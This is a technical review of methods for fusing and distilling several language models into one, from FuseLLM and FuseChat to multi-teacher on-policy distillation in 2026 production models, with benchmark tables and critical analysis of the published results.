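The training text was MiniPile, a collection of about a million varied documents. It has 1.8 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of what Llama-2 had trained on. One pass took about 33 hours on eight GPUs. The table gives the average accuracy on 27 reasoning tasks and on five commonsense tests, and the share of generated programs that worked across ten programming languages. The control is Llama-2 trained on the same text without the source models' probability tables.

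| Test | Llama-2 | OpenLLaMA | MPT | Control | FuseLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39.70 | 33.87 | 33.38 | 40.44 | 41.75 |
| Commonsense | 63.76 | 59.78 | 61.13 | 63.86 | 64.56 |
| Code | 14.63 | 18.11 | 17.26 | 14.83 | 15.56 |

FuseLLM beat Llama-2 by 2.05 points on reasoning, 0.80 on commonsense and 0.93 on code. The control gained only 0.74, 0.10 and 0.20, so most of the improvement came from the sources' tables. FuseLLM beat every source on reasoning and commonsense. On code, where Llama-2 was the weakest of the three sources, it stayed well below the other two. Starting from OpenLLaMA instead didn't solve the problem, since its code score fell from 18.11 to 17.75 after fusion. Wan and colleagues blame the training text, which they estimate was only 7.6% code.

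Another experiment distilled the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 into the 7-billion one. The larger teacher scored 47.92 on reasoning, far above any of the three sources, but its student reached only 40.88. Three different small teachers therefore helped the student more than one stronger teacher from its own family.

### Averaging the sources or picking one

Step 3 selects one source for each text, and the target learns only from that source. Wan and colleagues also tried averaging the three tables, giving more weight to the sources that predicted the text better. This is an arithmetic pool whose weights change from text to text.

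| Way of combining the tables | Reasoning | Commonsense | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 41.04 | 63.98 | 15.39 |
| Best source for each text | 41.75 | 64.56 | 15.56 |

Averaging still beat the control, though by only 0.12 points on commonsense, and selection beat averaging on all three benchmarks. An average can predict text better than any of its sources, so poor prediction doesn't explain why selection did better. For example, if one source gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, each source gives the whole text 0.09 while their average gives it 0.25. Wan and colleagues suggest that averaging blurs the sources' particular strengths. Alignment errors might also contribute. Llama-2's table fits the target's vocabulary exactly, so the target gets a table without alignment errors whenever Llama-2 is selected, but an average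 always includes the errors from the other two sources.

FuseLLM's best results show that a student can learn from different sources on different texts when the actual text determines which source to follow, but they don't show that it can inherit an average of those sources.

In a smaller experiment, Wan and colleagues trained three copies of Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter model, one on philosophy papers, one on patents and one on abstracts of medical research grants. They then fused the three copies using text from all three fields. On each specialist's own kind of text, the fused model kept 89% of the philosophy specialist's improvement over the original Pythia, 33% of the grants specialist's and 15% of the patent specialist's, though the patent specialist had improved very little. Averaged over the three fields, the fused model still predicted text better than the specialists' ensemble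 or a merger of their weights.

### FuseChat: pairs first, then merged weights

Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *FuseChat*, extended the method to six chat models of different sizes and architectures, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The target was a copy of one of them, the 7-billion-parameter OpenChat. Fusing all six at once worked badly, so they split the work into two stages. They first fused each of five copies of OpenChat with a different one of the other five models, using the same 95,000 dialogues. For each dialogue, the program again kept the table of whichever model predicted it better. They then merged the five students' weights, which was possible because all five had OpenChat's architecture.

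Their merging rule starts with the differences between each student's weights and OpenChat's. It keeps the changes that vary most between students, gives more influence to students whose weights changed more, and drops changes that go against the overall direction. If three students changed a weight by +0.03, +0.02 and −0.01, the rule drops the −0.01. Wan and colleagues also matched tokens by how often they lined up in the training dialogues instead of by spelling, which worked better.

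The table shows scores on two tests judged by GPT-4. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of questions on which GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one of its own, adjusted for answer length. The MT-Bench score is the average grade out of 10 across 80 dialogues.

| Model | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | 14.90 | 6.84 |
| OpenChat trained on the dialogues, no sources | 14.50 | 6.88 |
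| All sources fused at once | 13.43 | 6.99 |
| Five pairwise students | 14.98 to 16.52 | 7.17 to 7.24 |
| FuseChat (the five merged) | 17.16 | 7.38 |
| Mixtral (source) | 23.70 | 7.38 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion parameters (source) | 36.60 | 7.59 |

FuseChat matched the much larger Mixtral on MT-Bench but was far behind it on AlpacaEval. The merging rule mattered on MT-Bench, where averaging the five students' weights scored 7.03, lower than any of the five students alone. On AlpacaEval, averaging scored 17.12, almost the same as the full rule.

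The pairwise students are the best evidence on inheritance. Their MT-Bench scores differ by only 0.07, although their sources' scores ranged from 6.74 to 7.59. The student distilled from the weakest source, SOLAR, scored 7.17, even though SOLAR scored below OpenChat. If the students had mainly inherited their sources' abilities, the strongest source should have helped much more than the weakest. Some of the gain may instead come from training on soft labels of any kind, as in self-distillation. Distilling OpenChat into a copy of itself would test this, but the published comparison doesn't include that experiment. Wan and colleagues point out that students usually scored between OpenChat and their source in each subject area, but MT-Bench has only about ten dialogues per area.

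### Comparing sorted probabilities

*InfiFusion* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids aligning vocabularies. It builds on a loss that sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and compares them rank by rank, so a teacher that gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3 perfectly matches a student that gives "dog" 0.7 and "cat" 0.3. The student learns how evenly the teacher spreads its probability, but it has to learn the right tokens from the training text, which supplies the other half of the total loss. InfiFusion also keeps only the ten highest raw scores and rescales them to a common mean and spread, which removes most of the information about the teacher's overall confidence.

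The method still helped when the target was Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the sources were a general Qwen2.5 model, a Qwen2.5 coding model and Mistral Small. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Training for Phi-4 | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.08 |
| Training text only | 77.96 |
| Text and Mistral | 79.61 |
| Text, Mistral and the coding model | 79.45 |
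| Text, Mistral and the general Qwen model | 79.31 |
| Text and all three sources | 79.92 |

About 60% of the total gain came from the text and another third from Mistral. The other two sources together added 0.31 points, and adding either one alone to Mistral slightly lowered the score. Differences this small may be due to chance. When Yan and colleagues instead trained Phi-4 on answers written by the three sources, it scored 76.41, lower than when it was trained without any source. They suggest that the extra answers confused the model.

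Unlike in FuseChat, fusing all the sources at once did as well as fusing pairs and merging them (79.92 against 79.96), with about a third of the computation. This may be because the sources were closer to the target in size and ability. Yan and colleagues say their method needs sources that aren't far behind the target.

### Reasoning models

Yan and colleagues left to future work the fusion of reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Even with a single teacher, distilling these models is a problem when the teacher and student have different vocabularies. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, distilled a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia into four small Qwen3 students. An on-policy method that maps the teacher's token probabilities onto the student's vocabulary changed the students' average scores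 on three mathematics competitions by between −0.8 and +3.4 points.

Their own method uses only the teacher's written solution. The student attempts a problem without seeing the solution. A frozen copy of the student is then given the solution and scores the attempt token by token. If the attempt failed, training most heavily penalizes the tokens that the solution makes less likely under the copy. The student and its copy share a vocabulary, so their probabilities don't need aligning. All four students improved, by 1.2 to 4.4 points. Solutions from several teachers could presumably be used the same way, but the experiments used one teacher at a time.

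### Keeping the skills in separate packs

In *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models Via Modular SkillPacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) store what the target model learns from each source separately instead of merging it all into one set of weights. They train a copy of the target on each source's output, subtract the target's original weights, and compress the difference into a small "skill pack". For each question, a router usually adds the most relevant pack to the target. The router can be a small classifier or a fixed list of task types.

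They tested this on three specialist versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

| Model | Biomedicine | Finance | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA before specialist training | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 | 45.7 |
| The three specialists, each in its own field | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 | 49.7 |
| One student fused with FuseChat | 45.6 | 60.1 | 36.3 | 47.3 |
| LLaMA with skill packs | 47.2 | 63.4 | 38.2 | 49.6 |

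Du and colleagues describe the fused student as keeping 95% of the specialists' performance, but plain LLaMA already reaches 92%. Of the specialists' gains over plain LLaMA, the fused student kept 41% and the skill packs kept 97%. The packs added about 30% to the model's size. On a broader set of ten benchmarks, with Llama 3.1 as the target, the packs had a much smaller advantage over a single student distilled from several teachers (56.0 against 55.2).

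Du and colleagues also combined the outputs of two packs at once. With packs from similar chat models, this raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.42 to 26.28. With the finance, law and biomedicine packs, it made almost no difference (49.64 against 49.62). We would expect both results if averaging helps mainly when the members are about equally good at the same task.

### "Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?"

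*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) works with weights instead of probabilities. Its sources are adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a frozen model to one task. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The method, HeteroFusion, keeps the target adapter's A and trains a separate network to predict a correction to its B from the source adapters. It matches parts of the models by function, such as attention weights with attention weights, and filters out signals that look specific to one architecture.

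The main tests were six information-extraction tasks, such as finding names and relations in a text. The score is F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds. The target was a Llama model.

| Method | Qwen sources | Qwen and Mistral sources |
|---|---|---|
| FuseLLM | 63.15 | 60.32 |
| HeteroFusion | 71.38 | 71.31 |

Llama scored 67.60 when trained on the same small set of examples without any sources. FuseLLM scored below this baseline, and adding a second family of sources lowered its score further. HeteroFusion beat the baseline by almost four points but gained nothing from the second family. When Chen and colleagues added four unrelated experts to the pool, HeteroFusion scored 70.55 and FuseLLM 58.77. HeteroFusion's main strength seems to be that extra sources do little harm to its score.

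So the answer to the title's question is a qualified yes. Llama models fully trained on each task still averaged 78.42, seven points above the fused model. On GLUE, a more general set of language tests, HeteroFusion beat FuseLLM by only 1.2 points.

### When more teachers make the student worse

Teachers can also pass on their knowledge as written explanations, which any student can process using its own vocabulary. *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) tests whether conflicting explanations harm the student. The students are three small versions of Google's FLAN-T5. Each learns to answer multiple-choice questions on common sense, science and medicine, and to write a teacher's explanation.

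In the baseline method, TinyLLM, the student learns from every teacher's explanation. The researchers added four teachers one at a time, in this order: a larger FLAN-T5, Llama 2, the medical model BioMistral and Llama 3.1. They kept the total weight on explanations constant. The table gives the students' average accuracy.

| Number of teachers | Student with 77 million parameters | 248 million | 783 million |
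|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.45% | 53.59% | 62.50% |
| 2 | 42.61% | 55.33% | 63.61% |
| 3 | 40.58% | 53.13% | 62.51% |
| 4 | 41.45% | 52.76% | 62.53% |

Every student did best with two teachers. Students did worse with a third, and adding a fourth didn't make up the loss, even though it was the most accurate of the four. The researchers attribute the decline to conflict between the teachers' explanations. If a question asks what happens when a planet spins faster, one teacher may explain that its days get shorter and another that its years do, and the student has to learn both. But the researchers added the teachers in only one order, and the third, BioMistral, answered just 23% of the riddles in one test set correctly. The decline may therefore be due to a poor teacher and not to the number of teachers.

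"Knowledge purification" means giving the student one explanation per question. The researchers compared five ways to produce that explanation. In one, GPT-4 reads all the teachers' explanations and writes a combined version. In three others, a router takes only the question as input and chooses a teacher based on the teachers' records on similar questions, a text classifier, or a learned profile of each teacher. In the last, a selector trained by reinforcement learning chooses a teacher after processing both the question and the explanation. Its reward rises as the student's loss falls. The table shows the results for the largest student with four teachers.

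| What the student learned from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63.18% |
| One teacher's explanations (the best teacher for each test) | 62.76% |
| All four teachers' explanations | 62.53% |
| GPT-4's combined explanation | 63.32% |
| Router using records on similar questions | 64.50% |
| Router using a text classifier | 66.40% |
| Router using teacher profiles | 67.20% |
| Reinforcement-learning selector | 67.55% |

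For all three students, training on all four explanations was slightly worse than using none. Combining the explanations helped the largest student very little, while choosing one raised its accuracy by up to 4.4 points. With the selector, extra teachers also no longer lowered accuracy, and the largest student improved from 62.50% with one teacher to 67.55% with four.

But choosing may help because it tends to remove wrong explanations, rather than because it avoids conflict. The routers were trained on records of which teachers had answered correctly, and the selector has access to whether each teacher got the current training question right. None of the methods drops the wrong explanations and keeps all the correct ones, which would show whether several good explanations can still conflict.

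### Style, opinions and uncertainty

The fusion studies report benchmark scores and, in FuseLLM's case, how well the model predicts text. None of their main results shows whether the fused model adopted a source's writing style or opinions, or whether its uncertainty resembles that of the sources. GPT-4's grades may partly reflect style, but they don't identify which source the style came from. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that FuseChat's tests leave out hallucination, the tendency to state false things confidently. Du and colleagues suggest using skill packs for detoxification, but this would remove a behaviour without showing which source it came from. Benchmark gains are weak evidence of what the fused model inherited, particularly if cross-origin teachers influence a student's behaviour less than same-origin ones do.

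The clearest sign of inherited style comes from the single-teacher study of reasoning models. One teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose reasoning is hidden and whose final answers averaged 247 tokens. Students trained directly on those answers began to write short answers too, and the smallest student's average score fell from 10.8% to 2.8%. The other two teachers' solutions averaged about 4,000 tokens. None of the fusion studies reports what happens when one student learns from sources that differ this much in length.

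## Production reports: merging specialist teachers into one model

Fusion methods must handle differences between models from different developers. A company that trains its own specialists can avoid these differences by starting them all from one model, so that they share the student's vocabulary and architecture. Several large models of 2026 were built this way, using multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD).

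### The procedure

Ma and colleagues divide MOPD into three stages:

1. Engineers fine-tune a base model on example answers from every domain and save a copy of its weights, or checkpoint.
2. They copy the checkpoint once per skill and train each copy by reinforcement learning on that skill alone. For example, a mathematics specialist earns a reward for a correct answer, and a software specialist for code that works when run.
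3. They freeze the specialists and train the student, which starts from the same checkpoint, by on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The specialist for each prompt's domain scores the student's answer.

When each prompt has only one specialist, the specialists' effects on the student interact only through its weights. A training step that brings the student closer to the software specialist also changes the weights the student uses for mathematics.

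Handling a specialist's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token takes a lot of computing resources, so some programs use only its most likely tokens, which distorts the loss. Suppose a specialist gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. The reverse KL terms for those tokens sum to zero if the student matches these probabilities, but to −0.33 if the student gives them only 0.22 and 0.11. Training would therefore push the student's probability onto tokens outside the list. Ma and colleagues correct this by adding t(k) − s(k) to each term, which moves the minimum back to an exact match.

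MOPD has a precedent in game-playing agents. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one network to play several Atari games by distilling teachers that had each learned a single game. The student outperformed both its teachers and a network trained on the games jointly.

### Xiaomi's tests

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with five other ways to combine skills, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters. In mixed training, one model learns all the domains at once by reinforcement learning. In sequential training, it learns instruction following, then mathematics, then software. In offline fine-tuning, the student learns from answers the specialists generated. The last two methods merge the models without further training, either by averaging the specialists' weights or by adding each specialist's weight changes to the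 shared checkpoint.

The table shows what percentage of each specialist's gain over that checkpoint the combined model kept. A score of 100% means the combined model matched the specialist.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Sequential training | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Offline fine-tuning | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
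| Averaged weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Added weight changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

MOPD kept most of every specialist's gain, while most of the other methods had at least one clearly weak domain. In sequential training, for example, the model lost some of its mathematical ability while learning software. MOPD's lead over mixed training looks smaller in raw scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the MOPD model fixed 50.4% and the mixed-training model 48.8%, a difference of eight bugs. Mixed training also scored higher on two of the five benchmarks, and the comparison includes no repeated training runs.

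MOPD reached the specialists' level after about 25,000 answers in instruction following and 30,000 in software, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain to come close. But each specialist had already used at least 150,000 answers in its own training, so MOPD didn't use fewer in total. The practical advantage is that teams can train specialists in parallel, and a failed run sets back only one of them.

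The specialists' common origin mattered. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger and stronger model, the student's average mathematics score fell below where it started. With a loss over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the student solved under 1% of the problems. The reverse KL at the start of training was about 0.19 per token with Qwen3-235B, compared with 0.04 with the original specialist.

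Xiaomi also used MOPD for MiMo-V2-Flash, with specialists in five domains. The student matched or beat the relevant specialist on five of seven benchmarks. It scored lower on instruction following (66.7 against 68.9) and SWE-bench Verified (73.4 against 74.2), where it kept 84% and 88% of the specialists' gains, respectively. Ma and colleagues didn't run the other methods at this scale.

### Four more production models

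Four technical reports from 2026 describe similar training: *DeepSeek-V4*, *GLM-5* from Zhipu AI, *Motif 3* from the Korean company Motif Technologies, and *Beam Model Technical Report* from Reflection.

| Model | Teachers | Student's starting point | Teacher for each answer | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Not stated | Specialist for the domain | Whole vocabulary |
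| GLM-5 | Earlier checkpoints of the same model | Last checkpoint of sequential training | Checkpoint that had trained on the prompt's dataset | Only the token the student wrote |
| Motif 3 | Seven specialists | Checkpoint the specialists started from | Specialist for the domain | Only the token the student wrote |
| Beam | Two experts | Model fine-tuned on both experts' data and answers | Depends on the type of task, sometimes random | Whole vocabulary |

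DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning of its previous model with MOPD. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss as a weighted sum of the reverse KLs to all the specialists, of which there are more than ten. Taken literally, this formula would make their geometric pool the target on every prompt. But the text describes routing prompts to specialists, with mathematics prompts going to the mathematics specialist, and the software loads only one teacher's output layer at a time.

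DeepSeek also trained separate specialists to reason at different lengths. The finished model has three modes, from quick replies to very long reasoning, and the format of the text determines which one applies, so a student with such teachers doesn't have to compromise between a brief style and a lengthy one.

DeepSeek compares the whole vocabulary because estimates based on one token are noisy and often make training unstable. In Xiaomi's tests, however, the one-token loss did slightly better than the 64-token version (94% against 91%). *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Chinese retailer JD.com, found the opposite when the student started from merged weights. Fifty training steps raised the student's average score by 0.5 points with the one-token loss and by 1.7 to 2.0 points with losses over 16 tokens or more.

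*GLM-5* uses MOPD to counter forgetting. Zhipu trained the model for one goal after another, which gradually weakened the skills it had learned earlier. In a final stage, the checkpoints from the end of each earlier stage became the teachers. These teachers are earlier versions of the same model, so the student is in effect recovering its own past abilities. The description of this stage includes no measurements of how much the model had forgotten or how much it recovered.

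NVIDIA took a similar approach with Nemotron 3 Ultra, using an earlier checkpoint of the student as an extra teacher for areas that no specialist covered (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *Branch and Consolidate*). Without such a teacher, nothing in the loss preserves the student's performance in those areas as learning from the specialists changes its weights.

Beam is the exception to the rule of one fixed teacher per prompt. Its agentic expert specializes in reasoning and multi-step tasks, and its alignment expert in conversation, helpfulness and safety. The agentic expert always scores the student's answers for mathematics, code and search, and the alignment expert always scores them for safety and conversation. For instruction following and long documents, the program picks either expert with equal probability for each answer.

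Averaged over many answers, the loss at a given point in a text is the sum of half the reverse KL to each expert. The training target on these prompts is therefore the experts' geometric pool, even though the program never combines their probabilities.

The student sometimes outscored its teachers. On a test of reasoning over long documents, it scored 78.7, compared with 78.0 for the alignment expert and 66.3 for the agentic expert. On a simulated banking task, it scored 35.1, well above the alignment expert's 26.0, the only teacher score listed. The student may have combined the alignment expert's training in that area with the agentic expert's reasoning skills. On one software benchmark, however, it scored 40.2, below its teacher's 43.4.

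### Tuned offline distillation

Writing new answers throughout training takes a lot of compute, particularly when each answer involves many steps in a simulated environment. Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 avoided this by learning from answers that the specialists had already written, according to *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Apple and Duke University, tested whether MOPD's advantage over this method remains after careful tuning.

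The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of three specialists. One set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other covered household chores in a simulated home, online shopping and database queries, all as multi-step tasks. Each method used its own best learning rate, and the training examples included only the specialists' correct answers.

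All the methods then performed almost equally well. On the first set, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 98.2% of the specialists' gains with offline fine-tuning and 97.9% with MOPD. Across all the models, the best and worst methods were never more than 4.6 points apart, and neither approach was consistently better. MOPD took 383 and 416 GPU-hours on the two sets, while offline fine-tuning took 26 and 18. These figures exclude the one-time compute used to generate the specialists' answers.

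Both precautions affected the results. Changing only the learning rate moved the offline method's score by up to 11.3 points, and its best learning rate was about five times that of the on-policy methods. Filtering out incorrect answers raised the retained share of the gain by about 7 points for offline fine-tuning but by less than 2 points for MOPD. An on-policy student writes its own answers, so it depends less on the quality of the specialists' answers.

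Xie and colleagues also repeated an earlier comparison in which MOPD had led 31.2 to 25.7. After tuning and filtering, it led 32.6 to 32.1. In the repeat, they tuned on the same benchmarks they reported, which may inflate both methods' scores. Their main study used separate validation data.

Students with equal scores still behaved differently. With the 8-billion-parameter model, distillation shortened answers by 23% to 29% on the first set and lengthened them by 22% to 67% on the second. MOPD changed the length most on both sets.

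The difference between the methods was larger when the specialists were bigger than the student. Xie and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter specialists in the three multi-step tasks into a 1.7-billion-parameter student.

| Method | Share of the specialists' gains kept | Change on tests outside the specialists' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Offline fine-tuning | 99% | −14.8 points |
| MOPD | 73% | −3.3 points |

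The offline student learned more of its teachers' skill but lost more of its other abilities. Reverse KL on the student's own text may explain part of this, since it lets a student match a teacher on answers the student would already have written.

For Beam, Reflection first fine-tuned the student on the experts' answers. This was not enough to recover the performance of both experts, so it then used MOPD to close the remaining gap. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no scores for the intermediate model, so the size of that gap is unknown.

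### Starting from merged weights

Merging weights takes only minutes, so some researchers use it to give MOPD a better starting point. Chang and colleagues merged five specialists in scientific reasoning, questions about images, document reading, operating a screen, and understanding physical spaces. The original model averaged 58.1 over 19 benchmarks, and a model that matched the best specialist in every area would have averaged 70.9. The merged model scored 67.6, closing 74% of that gap before any distillation, and 50 steps of MOPD raised its score to 69.8, closing 92%. The original model reached only 66.5 after 50 steps of MOPD.

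The 74% is weaker evidence for merging than it seems. The document specialist had already trained on several areas, and it scored 68.4 on its own, more than the merged model. After 50 steps of MOPD, both starting points reached almost the same score (69.7 and 69.8). Another experiment by Chang and colleagues gives stronger evidence for merging. It used four specialists that had each trained on only one area, and after 100 steps the model that started from the merge was 1.4 points ahead of the best single specialist.

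Merging can also pass on skills that routing would miss. On physical spaces, the specialist that scored the student's answers was weaker on two of the benchmarks than other specialists, which never scored the student's answers in this area. The merged model kept some of those other specialists' strengths, and after MOPD it scored 57.1 in this area, compared with the scoring specialist's 56.0.

The next table shows what share of the specialists' gains each study's methods kept. The studies average over domains in slightly different ways, so small differences between rows mean little.

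| Study | Merged weights alone | Offline fine-tuning | MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | 33% or 86%, depending on the method | 82% | 94% |
| Xie and colleagues, 8 billion, varied skills | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Xie and colleagues, 1.7 billion, three multi-step tasks | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Chang and colleagues, 30 billion, images and text | 74% | not tested from the original model | 66% from the original model, 92% from merged weights |
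| Liang and colleagues, 35 billion, images and text | 24% to 42% | 11% | 30%, or 97% with their full method |

Liang and colleagues, at the video company Kuaishou, attribute their low figures to how far their specialists had moved from the shared checkpoint through reinforcement learning and large-scale fine-tuning. They measured this distance by comparing the 32 most likely next tokens of student and specialist. For general reasoning, the two lists overlapped by only 69%. Distance may not be the whole explanation, because Chang and colleagues got good results from merging specialists that had also gone through both kinds of training.

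The 11% for offline fine-tuning is also doubtful, because Liang and colleagues trained every baseline at the learning rate they had chosen for their own method, a practice Xie and colleagues criticize. That rate was a fifth of the best rate Xie and colleagues found for offline fine-tuning of their 8-billion-parameter model.

Liang and colleagues' full method starts from the average of the original student and all six specialists. It trains on prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the original student doesn't, and it gives every teacher equal weight. A frozen copy of the merged starting model serves as an additional teacher, scoring answers to prompts that the original student could already solve. After the main training, a short final stage repeats the merging and distillation for any skill that still lags. The table shows the share of the gains that remained when Liang and colleagues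 removed one component from the main stage.

| Version | Share of the specialists' gains kept |
|---|---|
| Main stage, complete | 91% |
| Without the merged start | 71% |
| With prompts chosen at random | 77% |
| Without equal weights for teachers | 61% |
| Without the frozen copy as a teacher | 61% |

These percentages exaggerate the practical differences. The specialists' average lead over the original student was only 3.6 points, so losing 30 percentage points without the frozen copy means losing about 1.1 points on the benchmarks. Kuaishou also measured four of the six skills only on internal benchmarks that it hasn't published.

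If the loss is a plain average over all tokens, a specialist whose prompts call for long answers has more influence on the student. In Kuaishou's data, answers to business tasks with tools averaged 5,400 tokens and answers about what an image shows averaged 1,100, so each business prompt counted for almost five times as much. Despite the extra weight, the student trained with this loss did worse on the business tasks than it had before distillation.

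### Missing controls and measurements

*Motif 3* compares the finished model only with other companies' models. MOPD may have contributed to its score of 74.9 on a test of work in a computer terminal, but so did the pretraining data, the fine-tuning and the specialist for such tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* states that MOPD avoids the performance loss common in mixed training and weight merging, but its account of that stage includes no side-by-side test. The controlled studies show that the result of such a test can depend on the learning rate, the choice of prompts and the distance between the specialists.

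Production reports also rarely measure fidelity, and they don't show whether the student is as confident as its teachers or writes as they do.

Motif's specialist for long documents earned a third of the full reward for declining to answer a question and nothing for a wrong answer, which teaches a model to admit ignorance. The mathematics specialist was rewarded for correct solutions and had no such partial reward for declining. The student learned from both, but its scores don't measure whether it admits ignorance on mathematics problems it can't solve. The chat specialist's training on Korean conversations favoured answers of 512 to 1,023 tokens, and the scores don't measure how far that preference spread to other subjects either.

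Reflection, unusually, looked for such effects. Its engineers worried about "split-braining", in which a merged model behaves like one teacher or the other depending on superficial features of the prompt. To test for it, they placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts, and found no significant drop in reasoning. But the models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave as the alignment expert had taught them. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no figures for how often this happened.

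## Controlled tests: which teacher the student comes to resemble

Production reports don't establish which teacher a merged model's behaviour came from. Li and colleagues tested this in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* by varying the teacher, the prompts it scored and its share of the training, first with one teacher and then with two. Their results cast doubt on a common assumption behind routing, that a teacher affects the student only in the subject whose prompts it scores.

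### One teacher, many subjects

Most of the student models Li and colleagues used were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen models on text from its reasoning model R1. They counted a teacher as same-origin only if it and the student shared a specific checkpoint. Polaris-7B, for example, is same-origin for the 7-billion-parameter student, from which its developers trained it, but cross-origin for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The cross-origin teachers were therefore still fairly closely related to the students, since they too came from Qwen models trained on R1's text.

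The first experiment used only mathematics problems. Li and colleagues separated the problems the teacher solved in all four attempts from those it solved in none, then trained students on 25,000 problems of one kind or the other, or on a random selection. All three groups of students reached nearly the same accuracy. A teacher that can't solve a problem can still judge whether the student's next step is sensible, so the student seems to learn how the teacher reasons rather than its answers.

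With a same-origin teacher, this reasoning carried over to other subjects. Students trained only on mathematics prompts came close to the teacher's level in programming, as did students trained on programming prompts. Training on programming, science or instruction-following prompts also improved mathematics. The effect can also be harmful. JustRL-1.5B, a teacher trained for mathematics, is worse at science than the student was at the start, and it pulled the student's science score below its starting point whether the prompts were about mathematics or science.

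An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this, although they ran it as a baseline for their own method. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student on prompts from mathematics, code and instruction following, with a code specialist as the only teacher. The student's mathematics score rose from 17.0 to 20.4, close to the code specialist's 20.6. These figures are averages over five training runs.

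Cross-origin teachers had a narrower influence. With these teachers, programming prompts improved programming much more than mathematics prompts did. A stronger teacher also didn't guarantee a stronger student. Light-R1-14B is more accurate than Polaris-7B, but its 7-billion-parameter student was much weaker and hardly improved on long problems made by chaining shorter ones. The cross-origin teacher was always the larger model in these comparisons, so size may explain part of the difference.

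Li and colleagues also measured how many of the 16 most likely next tokens the student and teacher shared. The overlap started higher with same-origin teachers and rose markedly during training. With cross-origin teachers it stayed flat or fell, even though the loss was the same. They infer that a same-origin student comes to resemble its teacher overall, while a cross-origin student matches its teacher mainly on the kind of text it trains on.

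### Two teachers and one student

The two-teacher experiment used JustRL-1.5B and Nemotron-1.5B, both trained by reinforcement learning from the student's own checkpoint. JustRL is better at mathematics. Nemotron, which was trained on many subjects, is much better at science and instruction following. In the first version, JustRL scored the student's answers to mathematics prompts and Nemotron scored the rest, which were half science and half instruction following. In the second, the teachers swapped subjects. Li and colleagues kept the total number of prompts fixed and varied how many went to each teacher.

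In the first version, the student's scores in science, programming and instruction following fell towards JustRL's lower scores as JustRL's share of the prompts grew. After the swap, these scores rose with Nemotron's share, although Nemotron now scored only mathematics answers. Li and colleagues call this a seesaw, because the student's abilities move towards those of whichever teacher has more of the prompts.

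The mathematics results are less clear-cut. The table gives the student's average accuracy on five sets of difficult problems. The student started at 8.8%, while JustRL scores 19.3% and Nemotron 16.7%.

| Share of prompts scored by JustRL | JustRL scores mathematics | JustRL scores science and instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.3% | 17.5% |
| 93% | 19.1% | not reported |
| 76% | 19.6% | 16.5% |
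| 50% | 19.1% | 15.8% |
| 24% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| 7% | 17.4% | not reported |
| 0% | 14.9% | 15.8% |

The 19.3% in the first row is doubtful, because the published figures for that student are identical to JustRL's on all five sets. In the rest of the column, mathematics performance hardly changed until JustRL's share of the prompts fell below a quarter. In the second column, it changed only when JustRL's share was well over half.

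Assigning subjects also matters. When each teacher had half of the prompts, the student reached 19.1% if JustRL taught mathematics and 15.8% if Nemotron did. That gap is larger than any change from moving JustRL's share between 24% and 93%. So routing gives a teacher more influence in its subject, though, as Li and colleagues say, it doesn't confine the teacher to that subject. They report one result per setting, so differences of half a point probably mean little.

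The order of training also matters. Li and colleagues trained one student first with Nemotron on science prompts, which raised its science score, and then with JustRL on mathematics prompts, which brought that score back towards its original level.

How much the seesaw hurts the student depends on how well the teachers perform outside their own subjects. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, no specialist was more than 1.3 points worse than the starting student in another specialist's subject, so a teacher's influence outside its own subject could do little harm. Routing each prompt by subject gave an average score of 30.2, close to the specialists' 30.5 in their own subjects. A company that tests a specialist only in its own subject would miss the risk from its weaknesses in other subjects.

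### When more mathematics data makes mathematics worse

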